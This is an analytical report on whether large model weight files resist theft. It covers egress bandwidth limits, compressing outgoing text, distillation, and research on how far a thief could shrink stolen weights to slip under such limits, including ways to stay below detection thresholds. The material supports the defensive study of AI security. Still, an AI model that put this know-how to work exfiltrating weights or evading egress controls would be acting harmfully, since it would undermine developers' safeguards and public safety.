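# Does the size of frontier model weights protect them from theft?

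## What can be stolen from an AI developer

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The largest models whose developers publish a count have more than two trillion weights, which fill a file of up to several terabytes (a terabyte, or TB, is a trillion bytes). Some security researchers and AI developers argue that a file this large is easier to guard than most secrets, because a thief has to get all of it out and a cap on outgoing data can make that slow and conspicuous. Whether they are right depends on how a thief might shrink or carry the file, and on how much of the model's ability a rival could acquire without taking the file.

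According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, attackers would want the weights more than anything else a developer owns, because they are the product of all the computing power, data and years of research that go into training. The report cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023. It estimated that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. (A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, on average about four characters of English.) Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, the plan of the network into which the weights fit, but RAND noted that an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights.

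### How large the file is

Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. The developer saves them to disk so that any suitable server can load them and run the same model. Engineers also call weights parameters, and the size of the file follows from how many there are and how much storage each one takes:

file size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Full-size weights are commonly stored at 16 bits per parameter. Developers can store them with fewer bits, which is called quantisation, but the model loses some accuracy.

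The leading closed developers do not publish the file sizes of their best models, and in 2024 RAND had only an outside estimate that GPT-4's weights were terabytes in size. Firm numbers come from open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are a fair but imperfect stand-in for closed ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), major open-weight releases since January 2025 have narrowed the capability gap with the leading closed models. A closed model could still be much larger, however.

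Two Chinese models released in summer 2026 show the range of sizes. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 in July with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen team published Qwen3.8 in August with 2.4 trillion. The download size for Kimi K3 comes from *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, by the programmer Willison (2026). The sizes below for Qwen3.8 come from *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B*, vLLM's guide to running the model on its open-source program for serving language models. The guide uses tebibytes (TiB), which are about a tenth larger than terabytes.

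| Model | Bits per parameter | Size by the formula | Published size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 | 16 | 4.8 TB | 4.45 TiB (4.89 TB) |
| Qwen3.8 | 8 | 2.4 TB | 2.27 TiB (2.50 TB) |
| Qwen3.8 | 4 | 1.2 TB | 1.32 TiB (1.45 TB) |
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 1.4 TB | 1.56 TB |

The formula is close at 16 and 8 bits but underestimates the file size at 4, because a "4-bit" file usually stores some parts of the model at higher precision. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that much of the network consists of many small sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them work on any one token. NVIDIA's deployment instructions, *Kimi-K3*, list the experts at 4 bits and the rest of the network at 16. Different builds shrink different parts. NVIDIA (2026) made its own 4-bit build of Qwen3.8, separate from the one in the table, and reported that going from 16 bits to 4 cut the disk size by a factor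 of about 2.5, compared with the factor of 4 given by the formula.

Kimi K3 has more parameters than Qwen3.8, but its file is less than a third the size of Qwen3.8's 16-bit file. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the company trained the model to work with 4-bit weights, starting at the stage where it learned from worked examples, and released it in that form. The file is not a cut-down copy of a larger one that Moonshot AI offers elsewhere. Kimi K3's successor also has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), a news report from November. A frontier weight file can therefore reasonably be described as "several terabytes", but its size depends on engineering choices as well as the model's capability.

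### Where the file sits and what a customer receives

To serve customers, a provider loads the weights from disk into the memory of its GPUs, the processors that do the model's arithmetic. Kimi K3 can "barely fit" in one NVIDIA DGX B300 server, which has eight GPUs, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026); it needs at least sixteen of the earlier B200 GPUs. Qwen3.8, stored at 16 bits per parameter, needs 24 B300 GPUs. Kimi K3 uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters on each token, but the servers must keep all of them in memory because the next token may use different ones.

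A provider with many customers runs many such groups of GPUs, and each group holds a complete copy of the weights. The stored file they load from is another copy. Moving that file within the data centre is routine and quick. vLLM measured 545 seconds to load the 1.32 TiB version of Qwen3.8 from shared storage, and 306 seconds with a better loading method. Size can therefore protect the weights only at the edge of the protected system, because a full copy can move within it in about five minutes.

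Customers have no access to the weights file. They send text to the model and receive its answers through an API (application programming interface). In Qwen's sample request, a programmer asks for a short function that merges two sorted lists. The API returns a reasoning trace, which is the intermediate text a model writes while working towards an answer, followed by the answer and a count of the tokens used. Moonshot AI's API also returns the reasoning. The large closed developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, generally hide the full trace and often send a summary of it with the answer. Some APIs have also offered numerical detail, such as the model's scores for the most likely next tokens.

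When Kimi K3 came out, Willison found that most companies hosting it charged $3 per million tokens sent to the model and $15 per million received from it. A million tokens of English is about four megabytes, roughly 1/400,000 the size of the K3 file.

### Four kinds of loss

**The complete weight file.** An intruder who copies a closed model the size of Kimi K3 from its developer's storage takes about 1.5 TB of data. The developer still has its own copy and its service runs as before, so the theft may go unnoticed. The intruder can then use the model's full capabilities without the developer's monitoring or restrictions, for as long as there is hardware to run it on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that nobody can recall weights once a developer has released them, and the same is true of a stolen copy that has spread. In 2024, RAND counted at least one such leak, and arguably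 two, among the most capable models of their time, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

**Some parameters, inferred from answers.** A model computes its answers from its weights, so the answers contain some information about the weights. An outsider who collects enough answers in enough numerical detail may be able to work out part of the network. For example, the last layer of a model with Qwen3.8's dimensions turns a list of 8,192 numbers, the model's internal representation of a token, into a score for each of 248,320 possible next tokens. This layer has about two billion weights, less than a tenth of one per cent of the total. A customer who recovered all of them would have received only API responses. The customer could not use this layer alone to answer questions, but could learn something from it about how the owner built the model.

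**A student trained on answers.** In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student learns to produce similar text. The data transferred consists of ordinary questions and answers. A million answers of a thousand tokens each take up about four gigabytes, about 1/400 the size of the K3 file. The teacher's owner still has its weights, and the student's developer produces a separate file of different weights. The student can also have a different architecture. How much of the teacher's ability the student acquires varies with the task and has to be measured by experiment.

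Distillation is a normal and lawful technique when a developer uses it on its own models. The developer trains a large, expensive model, has it write answers in bulk, and uses them to train a small model that is cheaper to run. Doing this with answers from somebody else's model, without permission, can be called "unauthorised distillation", a term that leaves open whether it is theft. Providers' terms of service commonly forbid customers to train competing models on the answers they receive, and some developers call a breach of that rule theft. Others object that the customer paid for the text and that breaking a contract is not the same as stealing. It is also unclear who, if anyone, owns text that a machine wrote, because American copyright law requires a human author. And the developers now complaining trained their own models on other people's writing, often without asking.

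*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) defines **algorithmic insights** as the techniques, methods and design know-how that make a developer's models better. They are hard to guard because they are spread across source code, documents, messages, experiments and the memories of staff. A few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal one.

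Kimi K3 uses a design idea that an engineer could explain to a colleague in one conversation. A model with hundreds of experts needs to spread the work among them, or a few do everything and the rest learn little. According to vLLM, earlier methods relied on rule-of-thumb adjustments, while K3 sets each expert's share from quantiles of the scores that decide which experts handle a token. Moonshot AI credits K3's new design, of which this is one part, with an improvement of about 2.5 times in scaling efficiency over its previous model, K2. Moonshot AI published the design, but if it had kept it secret, an employee could have taken it to a new job from memory. Moonshot AI would still have had the design but would no longer have been the only company that did. The new employer would still have needed the data, computing power and people to train a model.

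RAND made a similar comparison between weights and architecture. The architecture is far less information, it can leave "in the mind of an engineer", and many more people need to know it to do their jobs. Most people who work with the weights never need to read out the whole file, so a developer can put it behind an interface that resists copying. RAND gave this as a reason to concentrate on the weights, as the asset a developer has a realistic chance of securing. This is a sound reason to start with the weights, but it doesn't make them the easiest thing for a rival to get or the only thing worth getting.

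### Theft of weights and loss of capability

In all four cases the owner keeps what it had but loses exclusivity and, where the model could do serious harm, control over who uses it and for what. In this report, "theft of weights" means that a copy of the file leaves the owner's control, while "loss of capability" means that somebody else gains the ability to do what the owner's model does, by any route.

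Stealing a model's weights and copying its capabilities can happen separately. A thief who takes an encrypted weight file but never gets the key gains no capability. A company can gain a valuable capability without taking any weights if it trains a student model on a teacher model's output until the student programs as well as the teacher. A cap on outgoing data directly restricts theft of the weight file but hardly affects this kind of copying, because the student's training text leaves as output that the provider sells.

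Stealing a model's weights and training a student model on its answers also do different kinds of damage. A developer worried about its commercial lead may lose most of that lead to a student that is good at programming and mediocre at everything else. For a government worried about weapons or cyberattacks, theft of the complete weights is worse. A student learns only from the answers it is trained on, and the provider can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious customers and close their accounts. Those controls don't apply to a stolen file, and whoever holds it can retrain the model to stop refusing.

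## The argument that size protects weights

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research set out the argument in 2024 in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Exfiltration means moving data out of a protected system without permission. Most secret data, such as a dissident's emails or a company's source code, is small enough to smuggle out of almost any network, but model weights are far bigger. A developer could therefore set an upload limit, also called an egress limit, that keeps the total data sent out by the servers running a model below the size of the weight file. Even an attacker who controlled all of those servers could not then send the weights out over the network.

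Such a limit is appealing largely because it is simple. A developer can thoroughly check a device that counts the bits passing through one cable, but it cannot find every flaw in the millions of lines of code on its servers.

Greenblatt was cautious about the idea, saying he was not a security expert. He saw about a 25% chance that upload limits could fairly cheaply force attackers to get past the data centre's physical security, and about a 60% chance that restricting uploads and compressing the model's output would be a useful line of defence even without strong guarantees.

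### From proposal to practice

Anthropic adopted a version of the idea in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It announced more than 100 security controls, most of them familiar from other security-conscious companies. A less common one was "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold the weights. If an unusual amount of data starts to leave, security systems can block it. In its full report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic described the control as experimental and expected to lower the limits over time, until a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out before somebody noticed. The work had already helped the company learn what data was leaving its systems and why. Anthropic also saw the limits as a step towards keeping weights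 on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside.

The egress limits were still in place in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed them first among ten notable controls and claimed that they make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect, but gave no figure for the limit. The ASL-3 protections do not cover governments with advanced hacking tools, or insiders who have access to the systems that process weights. A security blogger's account of the company's next report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), said that the egress limits were still listed and that state attackers were still out of scope. Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls and did not say which six, so outsiders cannot tell whether the egress limits have a known weakness.

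In Greenblatt's strongest version, the servers never send out as much data as the weights file contains, so the theft fails even if nobody is watching. Anthropic's controls instead slow the thief down and rely on somebody noticing in time.

A third version comes from the SL5 Task Force, which is drawing up a security standard for AI developers. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the term in RAND's 2024 report for protection against the most capable states. More than 50 people from AI companies, data-centre operators, chip suppliers and national security are taking part, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first draft of the standard, was published in March. It assumes an attack with the resources of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

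Thiergart and colleagues' draft adds guidance to a catalogue of controls from NIST, the American standards agency. Under control SC-7(10), on preventing exfiltration, they propose that developers keep the weights in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated network in a single building, and use hardware to limit the data leaving it. The limit should hold even if nobody detects an attempted theft. They say this depends on the models being "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". If they aren't, a developer needs other controls.

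### The premises

Put together, these sources rest on five premises about the file, and people sometimes add a sixth about the model's capability:

- The weight file is large.
- A thief cannot shrink it much and still have a useful model.
- The file has to leave through a channel whose speed the defender controls.
- Legitimate traffic through that channel is small enough to allow a tight limit.
- The defender detects and stops a theft before the transfer ends.
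- A rival has no other way to get the model's capability.

The premises about the file support only the conclusion that the file is hard to move. (If the limit is as strict as in Greenblatt's strongest version, the defender doesn't even need to detect the theft.) The conclusion that the capability is safe also requires the premise about rivals.

Frontier weight files are several terabytes in size, as the argument assumes. The premise that a thief can't shrink the file much is in doubt, because Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) reported in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief could make it 16 to 100 times smaller. The premise that the file must leave over the network fails if an insider carries it out on a disk. The remaining premises, about the speed of the network channel, the volume of legitimate traffic and the time a defender has to respond, can be tested with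 simple arithmetic.

### How long a transfer takes

Take a model with 1.8 trillion parameters stored at 16 bits each. This is an assumed size, somewhat below the parameter counts of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. The file is 3.6 TB, or 28.8 trillion bits, and the time to send it is:

transfer time in seconds = file size in bits ÷ speed in bits per second

| Speed of the outgoing connection | Time to send 3.6 TB |
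|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 48 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 8 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 3.3 days |
| 10 Mbit/s | 33 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 333 days |

Size protects the weights only in combination with an enforced limit on transfer speed. Without a limit, a thief could take the whole file overnight at 1 Gbit/s, a speed some households can buy, or within an hour over the much faster connections that data centres use. At 1 Mbit/s the same theft would take most of a year, by which time the developer might well have a better model.

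Limits on outgoing data can be very low if they apply to only part of the traffic. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, proposed using a language model to check whether outgoing data looks like ordinary text. Text that passes could leave freely, and a strict limit would apply to the rest. If that limit were 1 GB a day, a thief would need 2,000 days to send a 2 TB file. A thief might still hide stolen data in permitted traffic, though Greenblatt expects that only a small fraction of that traffic could be used without anyone noticing.

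### How much text customers receive

A provider cannot set the limit below what its customers need. Suppose each user receives 240,000 bits of text a day, which is 30 kilobytes or about 7,500 tokens. A service with 100 million such users sends out 24 trillion bits (3 TB) a day, an average of 278 Mbit/s. At that rate, it takes 1.2 days to send customers as many bits as the weight file holds.

Other estimates are similar. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, studied how far a provider could compress its text to tighten an egress limit. In a post about the paper, *text compression can help secure model weights*, they estimated that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is about 1 TB. On those figures, an egress limit alone would delay theft by about a day. A commenter on the post, working from public statements by Google and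 others, estimated 1 to 10 TB of output per data centre per day and 1 to 10 TB per model, which again gives about a day. These are rough guesses, because the companies do not publish the numbers.

Software agents could make the traffic much heavier. The same post informally estimates that about 20 AI safety researchers, who use models through an API and through coding agents, together received about 5 GB a week. That is roughly 36 megabytes per person per day, about 1,200 times the 30 kilobytes assumed above. At that rate, some 84,000 people would receive as much data as the 100 million lighter users. Twenty researchers are a small and unusual sample, but a provider whose customers move from chatting to running agents should expect its minimum limit to rise.

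The protection depends on the file's size relative to the traffic. Some organisations run a public model with a private add-on, called a LoRA, that adapts it to their work. A LoRA may be only 10 to 200 megabytes. In the post's example, a thief could copy a LoRA out in 20 minutes to 8 hours under a limit just high enough for the 20 researchers' traffic.

### Greenblatt's forecast

Greenblatt had expected a better ratio, for a reason to do with how developers spend money. Under a rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling, a developer gets the best model for its training budget by using about 20 tokens of training text for each parameter. If it expected customers to use the model vastly more than that, it would do better to spend more on training and offer them a better model. So the number of tokens that a company's best model generates over its lifetime should not be wildly larger than its number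 of parameters. The following ratio shows what this means for an upload limit:

text sent ÷ size of file = (tokens generated ÷ parameters) × (bits sent per token ÷ bits per parameter)

A token of uncompressed English text takes about 32 bits. If a model generates 20 tokens for each of its parameters, and the weight file uses 16 bits per parameter, the provider sends out 40 times as much data as the file contains. If it could compress the text to 0.1 bits per token, it would send out only an eighth of the file's size. Storing weights at 4 bits, as in Kimi K3, makes both ratios four times higher, so a provider that uses fewer bits per weight to save memory weakens this defence.

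Greenblatt's worked example was GPT-6, then two generations away. He supposed that its weights would take up 100 TB and that the model would write a short book for every person on Earth, for a total of about 800 trillion tokens. Compressed to an optimistic 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights.

Greenblatt's figure of 800 trillion tokens no longer looks excessive. By the commenter's estimate, Google's models were already generating about 100 trillion tokens a month in July 2025, which would reach that figure in eight months. The estimate covers all of Google's models, so it overstates the traffic of any single one. Model files, however, seem to have grown much less than Greenblatt supposed. For the assumed file of 3.6 TB, 800 trillion tokens would come to nearly three times its size at 0.1 bits each, and to almost 900 times its size as plain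 text. Total uploads from a model that hundreds of millions of people use are therefore unlikely to stay below the size of its file. An upload limit can still slow a thief down, but the developer also has to notice the theft.

Some of what a model writes never needs to leave the data centre, so the defender can set a lower limit on outgoing data. Providers generally hide most of the reasoning trace, so a model that reasons for a long time before a short answer sends out far less than it generates. If the model drafts several answers and picks the best, only the chosen one has to leave. Customers' questions do not count against an outgoing limit because they travel inwards, and the 20 researchers sent about 20 times as much data as they received. A provider with ten data centres can also divide its traffic among them and give each a lower limit, although an intruder who had broken into all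 ten could take a different part of the weights from each.

The SL5 draft avoids most of the problem because it doesn't cover public services. Thiergart and colleagues designed the protected network for training and internal use, with no connection to outside networks. They had in mind a company that is close to automating its own AI research and earns more from that work than from selling access to the model. The staff and programs that need large volumes of data would sit inside the enclave, and the model could send out short plans for weaker models elsewhere to carry out. Under those conditions, the outputs may well be much smaller than the weights.

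Under this isolation, any transfer too large for the limit must travel on encrypted disks, which could rule out training one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues list this among their open questions.

### Images, audio and video

Outgoing data is easiest to limit when a model produces only text. If each of the 100 million users received one image of one megabyte a day, the images would come to 100 TB, about 28 times the size of the weights file. Under a limit high enough to allow those images, an attacker could send out the weights in 52 minutes. A minute of speech at 64 kbit/s takes 480 kilobytes, which is less than an image but as much data as the assumed user receives in 16 days of text. Video needs even more data.

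A provider can address this by generating images and video on separate servers, which need the weights of an image or video model but not those of the most capable language model. The language model can send them a short written description within its own tight limit on outgoing data, and the large media files then leave from servers that never held its weights. This does not work if the most capable model produces the images or speech itself. For that case, Karvonen suggested using weak models to compress images and audio before they leave and restore them on the other side, though he expected both to be harder to handle than text.

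### Compressing the text

Defenders can also shrink the text. Greenblatt proposed two data centres with a limited connection between them. The inner one holds the valuable model and a copy of a weak model that the developer could accept losing. The outer one deals with customers and holds only the weak model.

When a customer asks a question, the outer centre passes it inwards and the valuable model writes an answer. The weak model then predicts each token of that answer from the ones before it. The inner centre sends only the information that the weak model needs to correct its predictions, and the outer centre uses its own copy to rebuild the exact text. The method is called arithmetic coding, and the cost of each token is approximately:

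bits needed = −log₂(probability that the weak model gave to the token)

A token takes about 0.01 bits to encode if the weak model gave it a 99% probability, 1 bit if 50%, and 6.6 bits if 1%. Much of ordinary prose is predictable, so the average can be low.

Greenblatt's colleague Fabien Roger tested this with small open models. He trained a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers and found that the answers then took less than 1 bit per token, compared with about 32 for plain text. The result suggested that the 0.1 bits in the GPT-6 example could not be reached without further measures. The test was easy because the larger model always gave its single most likely answer.

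Rinberg and colleagues tested compression on chatbot replies from two large collections of real conversations. A general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters compressed the replies to 18% of their original size. Add-ons trained for particular subjects, such as medicine or mathematics, reduced this to 9%, or 10% when a program had to choose the add-on from the customer's question alone. For mathematics and coding problems, they also had the model rewrite each answer as briefly as possible before compressing it, which reduced the answers to about 3% of their original size.

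The table applies these results to the service with 100 million users, assuming its traffic compresses equally well. In each row, the limit equals the traffic, and the thief uses the full limit.

| How the text leaves | Text sent per day | Time to send 3.6 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 3 TB | 1.2 days |
| Compressed to 10% | 0.3 TB | 12 days |
| Shortened and compressed to 3% | 0.09 TB | 40 days |

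The 12-day estimate has the stronger evidence, because the 10% figure comes from real conversations and customers would receive exactly what the model wrote. In the last row, customers would receive a shortened answer, which may suit someone who wants the solution to an equation but not someone who asked for an essay.

Rinberg and colleagues also tested a more extreme method. A weak model attempts a problem, asks a stronger one ten yes-or-no questions and revises its answer, so only ten bits have to leave the protected system. The weak model then solved between 23% and 72% of the problems it had first got wrong on easier tests, and between 7% and 38% on harder ones. Rinberg and colleagues do not consider the method ready for use, because it often fails.

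Compression helps whichever side can shrink its data more. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this is the defender, because weights are generally harder to compress than text. But a thief who accepts some damage to the model may be able to compress the weights much further. At the low end of the compression range that Brown and colleagues reported, the 12 days would fall to 18 hours.

### Whether anyone notices in time

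The times in the table assume that the thief takes over the whole connection, so that no customer receives an answer. Another commenter on the post pointed out that somebody would surely notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. A careful thief would use less of the connection. How much they could use without disrupting the service depends on how much spare capacity the provider keeps for busy periods. If the limit is twice the average traffic, a thief could use the spare half and finish in 1.2 days while every customer still got an answer, but the volume of outgoing data would double. A thief who added only 5% to the uncompressed text traffic would need 24 days. If the text were compressed to a tenth of its size, adding 5% would take 240 days.

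Greenblatt suggested that the developer could make slow thefts even harder by regularly reordering the numbers inside the weights. This would not change how the model behaves, but pieces copied on different days would not fit together.

How long detection takes in practice is uncertain, but one recent case suggests it can be slow. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in April 2026 to get a key to its API, which gave them access to an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors never reached the weights. An egress limit would not have raised an alarm, because nobody was moving terabytes of data. But if an intruder copying weights went unnoticed for as long, a limit that delayed the theft by 24 days would be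 enough, while a delay of a day or two would be too short.

The same account describes a safeguard that failed without anybody noticing. For eleven months, the filters against biological misuse did not run on traffic from the companies that supply human feedback, and the setting that switched them off also switched off the records of what they would have caught. An egress limit that exists only as a software setting could fail in a similar way. Thiergart and colleagues therefore have good reason to want the limit in hardware, where it would hold even if the monitoring failed.

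### The file and the capability

A network limit can therefore make a multi-terabyte file slow to steal if the thief cannot shrink the file much and the model either serves few people or sends out only compressed text. For a popular public model that sends uncompressed text, the limit delays theft by about a day if the intruder uses the whole connection, and by longer if the intruder is trying to stay hidden.

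The wide conclusion does not follow from any of this, and the main proponents of egress limits don't claim it does. One of Greenblatt's remaining concerns was that attackers who had broken into a data centre could run the model there, without the developer's monitoring. He thought this considerably less bad than losing the weights but still a serious problem. Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets that need protection, because a rival could use them for distillation. They also include research that would help a rival build a comparable model, and RAND noted that algorithmic insights of this kind can leak in a conversation.

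According to the August account, Anthropic is making its models harder to copy through the API, with stricter checks on customers and defences against distillation. The company expects this to make stealing the weights more attractive. Conversely, if egress limits make the weight file harder to steal, a rival has more reason to collect the model's answers instead.

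## How much smaller a stolen copy can be made

A thief who can make the weights ten times smaller cuts the delay from an egress limit by a factor of ten. Engineers already shrink models for commercial reasons. A thief may be able to shrink the weights further, because they can tolerate a copy that works badly until it has had more training.

### How quantisation works

A 16-bit weight can take any of 65,536 values. Quantisation replaces it with a value from a much shorter list, which has 16 entries at 4 bits and four entries at 2 bits. In the 2-bit format that Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *ThinkBit*, use, every weight becomes −2, −1, 0 or 1, multiplied by a scale that it shares with 127 of its neighbours. If the scale is 0.02, a weight of 0.017 becomes 0.02 and a weight of −0.006 becomes 0. The scale itself takes 16 bits, so the cost is:

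bits per weight = 2 + 16 ÷ 128 = 2.125

A model can still work after its weights are rounded because each step of its arithmetic adds up thousands of weighted inputs, and many of the rounding errors cancel. Better methods choose the rounded values together, so that the error in one weight offsets the error in another.

Providers quantise mainly to save memory and gain speed. A server has to read weights from memory for every token it writes, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. In *GSQ*, Dadgarnia, Tabesh and colleagues (2026) stored Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at about 2 bits instead of 16 and got 6.2 times as many tokens per second from each GPU. Brown and colleagues note that providers commonly serve models at half or a quarter of full size, which means 8 or 4 bits. In *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026)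 found a good reason to stop at 4 bits, which gave the best balance between efficiency and reliability in tests on models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Reliability here includes how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that simple rounding caused small losses at 4 bits and above but large ones at 3. When they applied the same settings to twelve public models, the damage varied by a factor of about a hundred, so a result from one model is a weak guide to another.

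Labels such as "2-bit" and "4-bit" can understate a model's real size. Sukthanker and Cameron found that popular "2-bit" downloads of one small model took 2.8 to 3.6 bits per parameter. A thief has to move the whole file, so the relevant figure is the average over all parameters.

### Why a thief can accept a damaged copy

A provider needs the compressed model to work as it is. If the provider compressed a model until it stopped working and then retrained it at 16 bits per weight, the model would be full size again and the provider would have saved nothing.

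A thief needs the file to be small only while it crosses the network. Afterwards the thief can expand the weights to full size and train the model until it recovers some of what it lost in compression. The thief needs to do this extra training only once, and it can take little compute compared with the original training. In the main experiment by Brown and colleagues, it used 1 billion tokens, about 0.014% of the 7 trillion that Alibaba had used to train the model.

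Compressing the weights adds a risk for the thief, because it takes computing power on the victim's servers, where somebody might notice it. Brown and colleagues list this risk among the things their estimates leave out.

### What Brown and colleagues measured

Brown and colleagues compressed two small open models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, by replacing groups of weights with the closest match from a limited set of patterns. They then decompressed the weights and trained the models further. They tested what had survived with MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores about 25%, and compared their results with those of AQLM, an advanced quantisation method designed for running models rather than stealing them.

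| Model | Bits per parameter | Times smaller than at 16 bits | MMLU after repair | MMLU with AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | 1 | 56.5 (original) | – |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | 1 | 70.5 (original) | – |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
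| Qwen2-7B | about 1.5 | 11 | 48.5 | 34.0 |

Models with random weights that were given the same further training scored 25.6 and 27.4, close to guessing. The knowledge in the repaired models must therefore have come from the compressed weights, not from the repair.

At 1.15 bits, the repaired version of the smaller model lost only 1.6 points on MMLU, while the AQLM version did no better than guessing. But MMLU understates the damage. On ordinary web text, the repaired model's prediction error rose from 3.28 to 3.69, which means it gave the correct next token only about two-thirds as much probability as the original did.

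The method did much worse on the larger model. At 3 bits, it did no better than AQLM. At about 1.5 bits, the 7B model scored 48.5. The 1.5B model scored higher at 1.15 bits, in a file about a sixth of the size, so a thief would have been better off stealing the smaller model.

However, the 7B model was repaired with only 50 million tokens of further training, a twentieth of what the smaller model had, although it is nearly five times as large. The experiment therefore cannot separate the loss that no repair could undo from the loss caused by stopping the repair early. Sukthanker and Cameron's results suggest that the repair matters a great deal. Longer training on better data raised their 2-bit, 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, from 46.7 to 73.0 without changing its file size.

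### The headline of 16 to 100 times

An earlier workshop paper by Brown and Mazeika, *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, claimed compression of "up to" 16 times with minimal trade-offs. The 2026 paper claims 16 to 100 times. The measured results only roughly support 16 times, and only for the smaller model. Going from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15 is compression of 14 times, and at 28 times the model lost eight points. Compression of 100 times would mean 0.16 bits per parameter, far below any level in the table.

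The upper end comes from Brown and colleagues, who compressed Meta's Llama 3 70B to 0.1 bits per parameter, making it 160 times smaller. They found that the compressed weights were still numerically close to the originals, but they lacked the computing resources to run full evaluations, so nobody knows whether the compressed model could still answer questions.

There are good reasons to doubt that it could. The measure was the average squared difference between old and new weights, which also comes out low if the weights themselves are small numbers. Information theory sets a limit as well. For independent numbers that follow a bell curve, the best possible code leaves an error of:

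error ÷ variance of the numbers = 2^(−2 × bits per number)

If weights follow a bell curve, the smallest squared error that compression can achieve is 6% of their variance at 2 bits per weight, but 87% at 0.1 bits. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) notes that a standard transformation brings weights close to a bell curve, and that the best codes already come within about 10% of the limit at 2 bits. A useful copy at 0.1 bits would need either strong patterns in the weights for a code to exploit, or a repair after compression that restored most of the lost performance.

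How closely a compressed model's weights match the originals is also a poor guide to its ability. When Sukthanker and Cameron adjusted only the shared scales and a few other numbers in a 2-bit model, its MATH-500 score rose from 14.8 to 47.5, while the relative error in its weights barely changed, from 0.386 to 0.393.

### Reasoning and long tasks

A stolen frontier model is valuable mostly for work that takes many steps, such as solving hard problems or writing software. Multiple-choice tests can hide how much of this ability a model loses when it is compressed. Sukthanker and Cameron tested PrismML's 1.15-bit version of Qwen3-1.7B. It scored 41.7 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, compared with 55.5 for the original, but only 28.7 on MATH-500, compared with 91.2. Many of the 2-bit models they tested failed because they never finished their reasoning. The original 1.7B model finished 99% of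 its reasoning traces, while several 2-bit versions finished 55% to 88%.

Brown and colleagues' model at 1.15 bits may have degraded in the same way, but they didn't test a reasoning model. It could instead have done better than PrismML's, because they repaired it at full size, while PrismML's had to keep working in its small format.

Coding tasks show a similar gap. Kim studied Qwen3.8-27B on DeepSWE, a set of 113 software tasks that take an agent about 150 actions each. One published 3-bit version of the model came within a point of the original on AIME, a school mathematics competition, but solved 63% as many of the software tasks as the original. No published version at or below 3 bits solved more than 72% as many as the original.

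Kim then built new versions, using the model's own work as an agent to decide which details to keep. The original solved 44 tasks, and the new versions solved 47 at 3 bits, 46 at 2.5 bits and 33 at 2 bits. Each had only one attempt per task, so the small differences among the top three scores are noise. The 2.5-bit file is 8.4 GB. The original is 55.6 GB, but that includes parts for handling images. A thief could therefore plausibly shrink a 16-bit model of this kind by a factor of six with little loss in performance, without repairing it after the theft.

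### Whether larger models shrink further

If large models tolerate compression better than small ones, experiments on small models understate the danger to frontier weights. Brown and colleagues thought this likely, because the error in the weights fell with size across a family of models called Pythia. Tests of ability at about 2 bits point the same way. Sukthanker and Cameron applied one method to three models of the Qwen3 family:

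| Parameters | MATH-500, original | MATH-500, about 2 bits | AIME, original | AIME, about 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 91.2 | 73.0 | 41.4 | 12.3 |
| 8 billion | 96.9 | 92.2 | 71.2 | 46.9 |
| 14 billion | 97.5 | 94.8 | 73.6 | 57.7 |

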